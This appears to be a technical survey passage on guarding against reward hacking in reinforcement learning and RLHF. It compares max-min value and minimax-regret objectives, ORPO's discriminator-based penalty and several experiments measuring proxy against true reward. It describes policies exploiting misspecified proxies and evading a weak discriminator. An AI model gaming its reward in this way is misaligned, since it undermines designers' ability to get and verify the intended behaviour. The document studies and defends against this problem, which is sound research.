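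The designer can also use the weights to see where a policy is weak. The policy that always takes A, for example, fails if accuracy matters about twice as much as fluency. Someone who knows the task can judge whether that weighting is plausible and, if so, correct the proxy. A worst-case reward function with separate values for millions of state-action pairs would be much harder to interpret.

With several features, the adversary's problem has no simple solution formula, because the features may be correlated and the weights can't be negative. Liu and colleagues first transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance under the reference policy. Each transformed weight then has a formula that sets it to zero wherever it would otherwise be negative, and a numerical search finds the three multipliers. But each transformed feature is a mixture of the original ones,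 so keeping the transformed weights non-negative isn't quite the same as keeping the original weights non-negative. A designer who needs the weight on accuracy to be non-negative should check it after converting the weights back.

The transformation also requires the reference policy to behave in varied ways. If two features always rise and fall together under it, the data can't be used to tell their weights apart, and the method can't invert the matrix it needs to. Someone also has to supply the features, and Liu and colleagues did not attempt the linear version for the diabetes simulator because choosing among its many health measures requires medical knowledge.

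### Where the reference policy never goes

If the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, that pair's reward has no effect on the mean, the variance or the correlation, so the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low. Both Theorem 1 and ORPO's bound therefore exclude policies that visit such pairs, and quantilizers never take actions outside the base distribution.

Pairs that the reference policy rarely visits are almost as bad as pairs it never visits. If the policy spends a fraction $m$ of its time at a pair, the adversary can push that pair's reward down to roughly $-\sqrt{(1-r^2)/m}$. For a pair with an occupancy of one in a million and $r=0.6$, this is 800 standard deviations below average. Under a quantilizer's budget, the hidden cost at the same pair could reach a million times $k$.

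In theory the chi-squared penalty takes care of this, since it becomes infinite as soon as the policy visits a pair that the reference policy never does. In practice the agent has to estimate it. In a small discrete environment, a program can count visits. Elsewhere, both ORPO and the max-min method train a discriminator, a neural network $d(s,a)$ that learns to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's by minimising

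$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d})\big].$$

The discriminator's optimal output is $d=\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so $e^d$ estimates the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the average of $e^d-1$ over the policy's visits estimates $\chi^2$. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy.

A discriminator that has learned nothing outputs zero everywhere, which gives a loss of $2\log2\approx1.39$. The estimated ratio is then 1 and the estimated divergence is 0, so the penalty doesn't constrain the policy, however far it has moved from the reference policy. When Liu and colleagues ran the original ORPO code on the traffic task, the loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout training because each round included only a few discriminator updates. The resulting policies visited state-action pairs that the reference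 policy never did. With many more updates per round, the loss fell below 0.2 and the policies visited such pairs much less often.

More training does not solve the problem completely. In the diabetes task and a simulation of pandemic policy, extra updates hardly improved the discriminator, and its outputs stayed small for every policy. The policies could have kept to state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, or the discriminator could have failed to detect when they didn't. Liu and colleagues can't rule out the second explanation. A finite sample also can't distinguish a pair that the reference policy visits once in a million steps from one it never visits.

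They prove that the error in the estimated ratio shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows. Apart from a term for the network's limitations, 16 times as many samples halve the error bound. But the bound is on the average error over the reference policy's visits, so it gives the least weight to the rare pairs where an underestimate does the most harm.

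## Minimising worst-case regret instead of maximising worst-case value

Maximising worst-case value can make an agent give up large gains because every action is poor under one reward function. Suppose A and B are two answers to a prompt, C is a refusal to answer, and two reward functions fit the data equally well.

| | First reward function | Second reward function | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
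|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The agent with the highest worst-case value always refuses. Compared with always giving answer A, it gains 0.1 if the second function is right and loses 0.8 if the first is. The agent that minimises worst-case regret instead gives answer A 89% of the time and refuses 11% of the time, which keeps its regret to at most 0.09.

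Minimax regret (MMR) adds one step to the definitions of regret and worst-case regret given earlier, which is to choose the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest:

$$\mathrm{MMR}=\min_\pi\;\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R).$$

If the true reward is in the set, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than the minimax regret (MMR). The guarantee does not bound the reward itself, which may be low if every policy does badly.

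In inverse reward design and ensembles of reward models, adding a constant to one reward function could change which action had the best worst case. Minimising worst-case regret also avoids this problem, because the constant raises the expected reward of every policy equally, including the best one, and so leaves regret unchanged. Regret therefore suits rewards learned from comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores.

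The criterion comes from statistics. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) distinguishes a decision's loss, which corresponds to regret, from its negative income, or how little it earns. Savage thought guarding against the lowest income was far too pessimistic and could even lead a statistician to ignore all data. Savage defended minimising the largest loss as a compromise for a group whose members disagree. But the preface to the 1972 edition lists minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices, because Savage had come to believe that people should assign probabilities to what they don't know.

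A well-known objection to minimising worst-case regret is that adding an action the agent doesn't take can change its choice between two others. Suppose action A is worth 1.0 in one case and 0.5 in another, while action B is worth 0.8 in both. The largest regret is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, so the agent picks B. Now add an action D that is worth 1.5 in the first case and −1 in the second. The largest regrets become 0.5 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.8 for D, so the agent switches to A. A designer who uses regret therefore has to decide which actions to include in the comparison.

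### Choosing the next question

Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret to decide what to ask a person about their rewards. Their uncertainty set puts an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each state-action pair. For any policy, the adversary chooses the reward function in this set that maximises regret, and a rival policy that is optimal under that reward function. Together, these choices show where the agent could lose most.

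Each question is whether a pair's reward is at least $b$, the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halves the interval. To choose the pair, the program multiplies the width of each pair's interval by how often the agent's policy or the rival policy visits that pair, and picks the pair with the largest product, so it doesn't pick one that neither policy visits.

Suppose A is worth between 0.5 and 1.1, B between 0.7 and 0.9, and C between −1 and 0.6. C has the widest interval, but it is always worse than B, so asking about it is useless. The minimax regret policy takes A and B half the time each and has a worst-case regret of 0.20. The program asks whether A is worth at least 0.8. If the answer is yes, the best policy takes A 80% of the time. If the answer is no, it takes A 20% of the time. Either answer reduces the worst-case regret to 0.08.

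Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, giving 50 unknown rewards. On average, worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, but proving that took more questions. At the end, the intervals still had 68% of their original total width, so most of what the person could have said about their rewards wasn't needed to find the best policy. Always asking about the widest interval left only 16% of the width but reduced regret more slowly.

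A larger test, with 900 state-action pairs, involved dividing computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 107 different pairs. When the program chose its questions using the policy with the best worst-case value, its questions covered 68% of all pairs. The regret-based questions eventually led to a better worst-case value too, because they removed more of the uncertainty that mattered. In both tests, the answers came from a known reward function and were always correct. People would sometimes answer wrongly, and a wrong answer could permanently exclude the true reward from the set.

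### Why exact solutions are hard

Finding a policy's largest regret is harder than finding its worst-case value, because the adversary chooses a reward function and a rival policy together, and the objective multiplies the two. An algorithm also cannot work state by state, since that would let the adversary use a different reward function at each step.

Regan and Boutilier's method alternates between two problems. A linear program finds the policy with the least worst-case regret against a short list of reward functions. A second program then searches the whole set for the function that gives this policy the most regret, and adds it to the list. The process stops when no function in the set gives the policy more regret than those already listed. The search needs one 0-or-1 variable per state-action pair, so it is practical only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values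 makes the search much faster, and in random tests the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. However, the faster version can underestimate the regret, so its result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard in general. The adversary's rival policy is always optimal for some reward function in the set, so a linear program can find the minimax regret policy given a complete list of such policies. Their algorithm builds this list by dividing the set into regions, one for each policy, and moving from each region to its neighbours until it has found them all. It is orders of magnitude faster than the method it replaces, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the list, though the list can be enormous.

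### A simple case for language models

A language model has far too many possible responses for any of these algorithms. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) gives a formula for the worst-case regret in a special case.

If users value the same response differently, the true reward is a distribution over reward functions. For each prompt, the adversary may choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the proxy. This distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Because the proxy is a single reward function, it is just the average distance between the users' rewards and the proxy.

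A policy's expected reward depends only on the users' average reward. If the users' rewards lie an average distance of at most $\delta$ from the proxy, their average reward also lies within $\delta$ of it, and the adversary can produce any average within that distance by giving all users the same rewards. The set therefore reduces to a norm ball of radius $\delta$ for each prompt, like the balls described earlier. The method also ignores disagreement that cancels out. If half the users value a response 0.5 above the proxy and the other half 0.5 below it, the adversary has used some of its budget without causing any regret.

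If the policy can choose its responses to each prompt independently, the problem splits into one problem per prompt. A real language model shares its parameters across prompts, so it can only approximate the separate solutions.

Wang and colleagues measure distance with the $L_1$ norm, so $\delta$ caps the total error over all responses to a prompt. Suppose response $i$ turns out to be the best. Raising its reward by one unit increases the agent's regret by $1-\pi_i$, because the best policy gains 1 and the agent gains only $\pi_i$. Lowering the reward of another response $j$ increases regret by $\pi_j$, which is never more than $1-\pi_i$. The adversary can therefore do no better than to spend the whole budget on raising one response, and the worst-case regret is

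$$\max_i\big[\tilde R_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big]-\sum_j\pi_j\tilde R_j.$$

The adversary picks the response with the highest $\tilde R_i-\delta\pi_i$, which is one that the proxy scores well but the policy seldom gives.

The policy that minimises this regret follows a water-filling rule. Pick a level $t$ and give every response except the top one the probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(0,\ \tilde R_i-t)}{\delta},$$

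with all the remaining probability going to the top response. This brings $\tilde R_i-\delta\pi_i$ down to at most $t$ for every response. Lowering $t$ protects the agent against missed opportunities but moves probability to responses with lower proxy reward. It is worth continuing as long as the gaps between the top score and the other scores above $t$ add up to no more than $\delta$, and there is enough probability to go round.

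In the three-action example with $\delta=0.5$, the level is 0.65, so the policy chooses A with probability 0.7, B with probability $(0.8-0.65)/0.5=0.3$, and C with probability 0. The table compares this policy with the greedy policy and with the policy that has the best worst-case value for the same budget.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | True reward if the proxy is right | If A is worth 0.5 | If A is worth 1.5 | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
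|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 70%, 30%, 0% (regret) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 1.29 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% (value) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The value policy does better than the regret policy if the proxy overrates A, and worse if the proxy is right or underrates A. Its worst-case regret is higher than even the greedy policy's, because it gives up so much when A is excellent. It also keeps the same even split at budgets from 0.2 to 1.4, whereas the regret policy gradually takes A less often, from 100% of the time at a budget of 0.2 to 57% at 1.4.

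The two criteria differ more when there are many good responses. Suppose A scores 1.0, ten other responses score 0.8, and the budget is 1. The adversary could raise any of the ten, so the agent would have to move probability to all of them to protect itself. Giving each an extra 1% lowers expected proxy reward by 0.02 and reduces the possible regret by only 0.01, so the regret policy always chooses A. The value policy spreads its probability evenly over all eleven responses and has an expected proxy reward of 0.82.

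A cap on the error in each reward, called an $L_\infty$ budget, doesn't change which policy has the best worst-case value, but it can change which policy has the lowest worst-case regret. Minimising worst-case regret under this cap gives the same policy as under an $L_1$ budget twice as large. If each reward may be wrong by up to 0.25, that policy is again 70% A and 30% B, and its worst-case regret is 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the greedy policy.

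### From the formula to a training bonus

Differentiating the worst-case regret gives a training rule. The agent adds $\delta$ to the reward of whichever response has the highest $\tilde R_i-\delta\pi_i$, then trains as usual. If the policy always takes A in the example, B gets the bonus, which raises its reward to 1.3, and training shifts the policy towards B. If the policy splits evenly, A gets the bonus and training shifts the policy back towards A. The two effects balance when the policy takes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

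This looks like the opposite of the pessimism that Hahami and colleagues describe, because the regret method never lowers a reward. It keeps the policy from concentrating on one response by raising the rewards of the responses it rarely chooses.

A program can't find the response with the highest $\tilde R_i-\delta\pi_i$, because it sees only a few sampled responses to each prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore share the bonus out smoothly:

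$$\tilde R_i+\delta\,\sigma_i,\qquad \sigma_i=\frac{e^{(\tilde R_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\tilde R_j-\delta\pi_j)/\tau}}.$$

At a low temperature $\tau$, nearly all of the bonus goes to one response. A higher $\tau$ spreads the bonus over more responses, which makes it easier to estimate from samples but moves the objective away from the exact one. The error is at most $\tau\log n$ for $n$ possible responses. This bound is too loose to be useful for a language model. With 128-token responses, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and the main experiment's $\tau=2$, it is about 3,000, while rewards in that experiment changed by only a few units.

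The bonus fits into GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The program estimates each response's share of the bonus from the group, adds it to the proxy reward and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. There is no KL penalty, and the extra computation is negligible. The $L_1$ norm makes this estimate possible because a response's bonus factor then depends only on its own probability. For norms between $L_1$ and $L_\infty$, the factor depends on the whole distribution, most of which the program never samples.

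Whole responses have very small probabilities, so the program first rescales them to add up to one within the group and rescales the budget to match. The rescaling assumes that the sampled responses are about equally likely. In a group of two with equal scores, $\tau=2$ and a budget of 5 (the default of 2.5 per sampled response), each response gets a bonus of 2.5 if the two are equally likely. If one is 999 times as likely as the other, the bonuses are about 0.001 and 0.01. Long responses often differ in probability by much more than that, and the formula then gives almost no bonus to any of them. So it is unclear how closely practical training follows the theory, although the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, against 0.79 for maximising worst-case value.

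### When the proxy ranks responses correctly

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that regret is the better criterion. They prove that if the proxy ranks all responses to a prompt correctly but gives them the wrong values, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy with the same budget. It earns more if the two policies differ and no two responses are equally good.

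The proof compares how the two policies spread their probability. The value policy divides it evenly among a number of top-ranked responses. The regret policy uses no more responses than that and favours the higher-ranked ones. For every $j$, it therefore gives at least as much total probability to the top $j$ responses, and if the ranking is correct, moving probability up the ranking can't lower true reward. In the three-action example, the regret policy moves 20% of the probability from B to A, so its advantage is

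$$0.2\,\big(R(A)-R(B)\big).$$

This is 0.14 if A is worth 1.5 and −0.06 if A is worth 0.5. The theorem covers only the first case.

The assumption removes the need for robustness, because if the proxy ranks every response correctly, the greedy policy is optimal and earns more than either robust policy. True reward also could not fall as optimisation moved probability towards the higher-scoring responses to a prompt, although it did fall in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the methods performed similarly when the proxy agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs.

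Reward hacking often consists of the error that the theorem rules out, a mistake about which responses are best. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse policies trained with a KL penalty when the proxy ranks part of the range in reverse order. Such a policy gives exponentially more weight to higher scores, so mistakes near the top matter most. If the proxy reverses the top 40% of responses, strong optimisation ends at a response that is better than only 60% of the reference policy's. A proxy that ranks just the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result at a moderate KL divergence. Their experiments are consistent with this analysis. They trained language models on written grading criteria, which another model had refined by comparing pairs of responses. The trained model won 36.8% of comparisons with a stronger model on general prompts when the criteria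 were refined using one pair of excellent responses per prompt, and 33.5% when the pair was merely good.

An error in the highest score can reverse the theorem's conclusion by a wide margin. In the earlier example where the reward model scored C at 1.7 instead of 0.2, a budget of 1.5 is just large enough to cover the mistake. The regret policy takes C 87% of the time and A 13%, and earns a true reward of 0.31. The value policy takes each action a third of the time and earns 0.67. The regret policy favours C because the same budget also allows C to be worth 3.2, in which case avoiding it would cause large regret. The norm ball treats overestimating C and underestimating it alike. But the highest of many uncertain scores is more likely to be too high than too low, so a designer has reason to worry more about the overestimate.

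Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, doesn't reveal such errors, because it counts how often the model prefers the right response and treats every mistake equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple class of policies that errors on low-scoring or very improbable responses usually do little harm in training, whereas a bad response with a high score can cause reward hacking. Wang and colleagues' main proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, but this figure doesn't show whether the other 14.3% involved the top responses.

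The result about improbable responses also makes the example with C less alarming. A response affects each training update in proportion to its current probability, so training may end before it reaches a rare response whose score, or regret bonus, is far too high. This protection weakens quickly as training gets longer, because the maximum initial probability that Shang and colleagues' theorem allows for such responses shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

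### The coverage argument

Wang and colleagues' other argument doesn't need a correct ranking. It considers only policies within some distance of the initial one, and assumes that the proxy's average error is at most $\varepsilon$ when each response counts in proportion to its frequency $\mu$ in the reward model's training data. The adversary can then make large errors on rare responses. If $\pi^*$ is the best nearby policy under the true reward, the regret of the value policy is at most

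$$2\varepsilon\,\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)},$$

and the regret of the regret policy is at most

$$2\varepsilon\,\max_{\beta}\max_y\frac{|\beta(y)-\pi^*(y)|}{\mu(y)},$$

where $\beta$ ranges over nearby policies that are best under some reward function in the set. These are the formulas for a single prompt. The value bound depends on everything $\pi^*$ does that the data rarely cover. The regret bound depends only on where $\pi^*$ differs from its rivals, so a poorly covered response that they all give equally often cancels out.

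The cancellation can be complete, but the regret bound can also be much worse. Suppose the initial policy and the data both have 60% A, 39% B and 1% C, and the true rewards match the proxy. If a policy may move up to 5% of its probability, the best nearby policy is 65% A and 35% B.

| Allowed average error $\varepsilon$ | Bound for the value policy | Bound for the regret policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 |
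| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With the smaller error, the adversary can't change the ranking, so the best nearby policy has no rivals. With the larger error, it can raise C's reward from 0.2 to 1.2, because C makes up only 1% of the data. A policy that moves 5% of its probability from B to C is then a rival, and the regret bound is more than five times the value bound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the relative term can be as large as the sum of the two policies' absolute terms. Both formulas are upper limits, so a larger one doesn't prove that the policy is worse. But the regret bound loses its advantage when a rarely seen response might be the best one, which a designer who fears reward hacking usually can't rule out.

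## How robust objectives compare with true reward in experiments

Experimenters need a substitute for the true reward because nobody has written it down. In simulated tasks, they write a second reward function and hide it from the agent. For language models, they usually use a gold reward model. Each policy gets a worst-case score, which robust training tries to raise, and a score under the substitute, which represents what the designer wants. The policy with the best worst-case score often doesn't earn the most true reward.

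### Five tasks with a hidden reward

ORPO, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, penalises a policy for moving its occupancy measure away from the reference policy's. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu and colleagues compared ORPO with their own max-min method on five tasks, with agents trained only on the proxy reward.

| Task | Proxy reward | Hidden true reward |
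|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed, acceleration and distance between cars | The same, with commute time in place of speed |
| Pandemic policy | Infections, level of restrictions and smoothness of changes | The same, plus a political cost |
| Blood glucose | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk from blood glucose |
| Tomato watering | Watered tomatoes, plus a bonus for being at a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes |
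| RLHF | Score from a 70-million-parameter model | Score from an 8-billion-parameter model |

The comparison includes two variants. One is ORPO with much more training for the discriminator, the network that estimates how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. The other is linear max-min, whose adversary may use only weighted sums of the proxy's features. Liu and colleagues trained each policy with five random seeds. The average true rewards were as follows (higher is better).

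| Task | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

The worst-case scores look very different. They measure improvement over the reference policy in standard deviations, so the reference policy itself scores 0.

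| Task | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | 0 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomato | 0 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| RLHF | 0 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Among the trained policies, max-min had the best worst-case score in every task except tomato watering. It earned the most true reward only in the glucose task, where its lead over the ORPO variant was much smaller than the variation between runs. Ordinary ORPO earned the most in traffic, tomato watering and RLHF, and linear max-min earned the most in the pandemic task.

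In the pandemic task, ORPO raised the proxy reward from −12.0 to −10.6 but lowered true reward from −12.0 to −12.8. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, this is reward hacking. The proxy omits the political cost, and ORPO's policy incurred it. The max-min policy incurred none, so its proxy and true rewards are both −11.0. Linear max-min accepted some political cost in exchange for a much larger gain on the rest of the reward, and came out ahead. (The paper's normalised results imply a true reward of −9.1 for this policy instead of −9.9, which would make its lead larger.)

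In tomato watering, each trained policy's proxy reward equals its true reward, which means none of them collected the sprinkler bonus. ORPO leads there because it waters more tomatoes. The RLHF comparison also included an ensemble of reward models, which had the highest proxy score of any method (−0.17, against −0.21 for max-min and −0.23 for ORPO) but the lowest true score of the three (16.12).

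No trained policy matches the reference policy's worst-case score of 0. In traffic, the max-min policy could lose up to 268 standard deviations in the worst case, but it actually gained 12.7. The gap is larger for ORPO, which has a worst-case score of −19,600 and actually gained 16.9. These extreme worst cases come from reward functions that put a huge penalty on state-action pairs the reference policy hardly ever visits, and the hidden reward was very different from those functions.

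Restricting the adversary to sensible features brings the worst-case scores down to a plausible size. When the adversary can choose only weighted sums of the proxy's features, linear max-min scores 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, so it is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy under any reward the adversary can choose. But those rewards don't include the hidden reward, because the traffic proxy lacks commute time and the pandemic proxy lacks political cost. When Liu and colleagues gave the adversary the hidden reward's features, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The ordinary max-min policies stayed at −0.06 and −1.11. Linear max-min therefore earned a lot of true reward in both tasks, but its guarantee did not cover that reward.

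Liu and colleagues also tested the policies on many rewards instead of one. For each of several correlation levels, they drew 1,000 random weightings of the hidden reward's features. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, max-min had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. Max-min also came first in a similar test with 20 randomly perturbed rewards in tomato watering. ORPO therefore did best on the single hidden reward in traffic and tomato watering, while max-min did better across rewards drawn from the kind of set it was designed for.

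### Choices that affect the comparison

The worst-case scores use the same correlation $r$ that the max-min policy trained against, which favours max-min. The scores also depend heavily on $r$. The traffic policy trained at $r=0.3$ scores −268 when evaluated at $r=0.3$, but −2,795 at $r=0.1$ and −22 at $r=0.9$.

The evaluation also favours ORPO by leaving out trajectories that contain state-action pairs the reference policy never visits. Liu and colleagues excluded these because the true worst case has no lower limit for a policy that visits such pairs. They reported separately how much time each policy spends at them. In traffic, this was about 0.04% for ORPO, 0.02% for ORPO with the better discriminator, and zero for both max-min policies.

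In tomato watering, ORPO with the better discriminator scores best when pairs that the reference policy doesn't cover are excluded, but it spends three times as long as max-min on those pairs (0.003% of the time against 0.001%). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that max-min is more robust. But both shares are so small that max-min comes out ahead only if the reward for the worst of these pairs is more than about 13,000 standard deviations below average. That is hard to imagine here, because the number of watered tomatoes can't fall below zero.

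ORPO had another advantage on true reward. Liu and colleagues note that its $r$ was the one that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not know. They chose max-min's $r$ by its worst-case score, which a designer can estimate without knowing the true reward.

The reported gains in true reward for glucose and RLHF also appear to exceed a theoretical limit. By the inequality behind ORPO's bound, no policy can gain more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations under any reward function. Calculated from the max-min policy's proxy gain and worst-case score, this limit is about 239 for glucose and 1 for RLHF, but the reported gains are about 6,300 and 5.4. Either the columns use different scales, or the discriminator greatly underestimated how far the policies had moved, which would make the worst-case scores too optimistic. In either case, one can't subtract one column from the other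 for these two tasks.

### Results at other budgets

Liu and colleagues also trained a max-min policy at every $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, in every task except RLHF. Most of these policies earned less true reward than the reference policy.

| Task | Reference | Values of $r$ that beat it | Lowest true reward | Highest true reward | At the chosen $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | 0.3 and 0.4 | −1,428 | −733 | −750 (0.3) |
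| Pandemic | −12.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −19.3 | −11.0 | −11.0 (0.7) |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −169.3 | −33.3 | −48.2 (0.9) |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.13 | 8.24 | 8.24 (0.4) |

Policies trained at the lowest correlations did badly in all four tasks, with true reward far below the reference policy's at $r=0.1$. Liu and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but caution can't fully explain it, because a sufficiently cautious agent would copy the reference policy and get a worst-case score of 0. The traffic policy trained at $r=0.1$ had a worst-case score of −34,300, so training failed even to optimise worst-case reward. At this setting, the penalty has about ten times the weight of the proxy and is estimated with an imperfect discriminator, so errors in the estimate may have dominated training.

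Other work also suggests that max-min training often stops short of the best worst-case policy. An adversary can waste effort on potential-based shaping, which adds to each reward the discounted change in some function of the state. Shaping shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount, so the agent learns nothing from it. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prevents the adversary from using shaping. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the resulting policies reached a substantially higher worst-case return than ordinary max-min training with the same budget. This is evidence that the method solves the max-min problem better, but it doesn't show whether the solution earns more true reward.

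The worst-case score was still useful for choosing $r$. In traffic, the two settings with the best scores were the only ones that beat the reference policy, as were the top three in the glucose task. The score was less useful for ranking these good settings. In the glucose task, the policy with the best score earned a true reward of −48,200, while the policy with the second-best score earned −33,300.

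Worst-case score and true reward disagree most strikingly in tomato watering. Liu and colleagues scored the policies trained at $r=0.1$ and $r=0.4$ against the same adversary, which used $r=0.4$ and only the pairs that the reference policy covers. The $r=0.1$ policy had the better worst-case score, −1.12 compared with −1.37. But it watered almost nothing, and its true reward was 0.13, while the $r=0.4$ policy's was 8.24.

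ORPO's results depended on tuning too. In theory, its penalty weight should be $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which changes only by a factor of about 2.3 as $r$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9. In tomato watering, all nine weights in a sweep of that range produced policies with a true reward below 1, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy and 9.10 for ORPO in the main comparison. The weight that produced the 9.10 lay outside that range. In the pandemic task, by contrast, the main comparison understates ORPO's performance. All nine policies in the sweep beat the −12.8 reported there, and the best reached −11.45, better than the reference policy.

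### Ensembles, regret and worst-case value in language models

The first evidence for pessimism in RLHF came from ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, both from 2024 conference papers. According to Hahami and colleagues, both found that combining reward models pessimistically reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated.

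Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of worst-case value with worst-case regret. Their policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters. It wrote responses of at most 128 tokens to prompts from a public conversation dataset. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, and another reward model served as the gold standard.

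Wang and colleagues built the regret method on GRPO, which reinforces responses that score above their group's average, and used groups of 16 responses. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), instead trains a second network to predict reward and reinforces responses that score above the prediction. None of the methods used a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues trained for 300 updates, tested on 512 held-out prompts every five updates, and averaged the results over five seeds.

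The table gives each method's highest gold reward during training, with its proxy reward and distance from the initial model at that point. Rewards are improvements over the initial model.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward | Proxy minus gold | KL from initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, shared bonus | 1.43 | 2.53 | 1.10 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 1.53 | 38.8 |
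| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 1.15 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, single bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 1.25 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 1.67 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 1.88 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 1.61 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 2.03 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 1.76 | 33.3 |

BSPO discourages responses unlike the training data, and InfoRM penalises responses using a second reward model that compresses its inputs. Both did worse than GRPO with no protection, as did the ensembles and the worst-case-value method.

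The regret method's lead depends on how it distributes its bonus. The top-scoring version shares the bonus smoothly among the sampled responses and increases the budget as the policy moves away from the initial model. The simpler version, which follows the exact formula most directly, gives the entire bonus to one sampled response and scored 1.17, below both PPO and GRPO. The evidence that the regret method beats worst-case value is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats ordinary training.

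Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result for worst-case value to excessive pessimism. At its peak, however, the worst-case policy had moved as far from the initial model as the best regret policy (a KL divergence of 33.3 against 32.5) and gained as much proxy reward (2.55 against 2.53), but its responses had lower gold reward. Pessimism alone should have kept the policy close to the initial model or limited its gain in proxy reward. One possible reason for the lower gold reward is that an $L_1$ adversary cuts the reward of the policy's most probable response, so training pushes the policy towards rarer responses, on which the proxy may be less accurate.

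Wang and colleagues also tuned the two methods by different amounts. They tried 20 combinations of temperature and budget growth rate for the best version of the regret method, but used a fixed budget for the worst-case-value method. The ensembles' five members started from small general-purpose text models, whereas the main proxy started from an existing reward model that they trained further. The ensembles may therefore have scored low partly because their members were weaker, and not only because of how they were combined.

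The gold model was not used in the training updates, but it influenced the experiment in other ways. It labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to fine-tune the main proxy. Wang and colleagues describe using it on a small set of responses to get a starting value for the budget, and then to tune the other settings. Its scores also determined the peak of each run. A developer without a gold model would not know when to stop training, so the peaks show what each method could achieve if training stopped at the best point.

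Two further tests varied the quality of the proxy, which in the main test agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Without the extra training, the small proxy agreed on only 73.6%, the methods' gold rewards differed more, and overoptimisation was more severe. With the larger proxy, which agreed on 95.2%, even the worst-case value method did about as well as the others. Wang and colleagues give these results as graphs and descriptions, without scores. They conclude that the regret method helps most when the proxy is informative but imperfect. Noise in a very poor proxy limits every method, while a nearly perfect proxy has little error to guard against.

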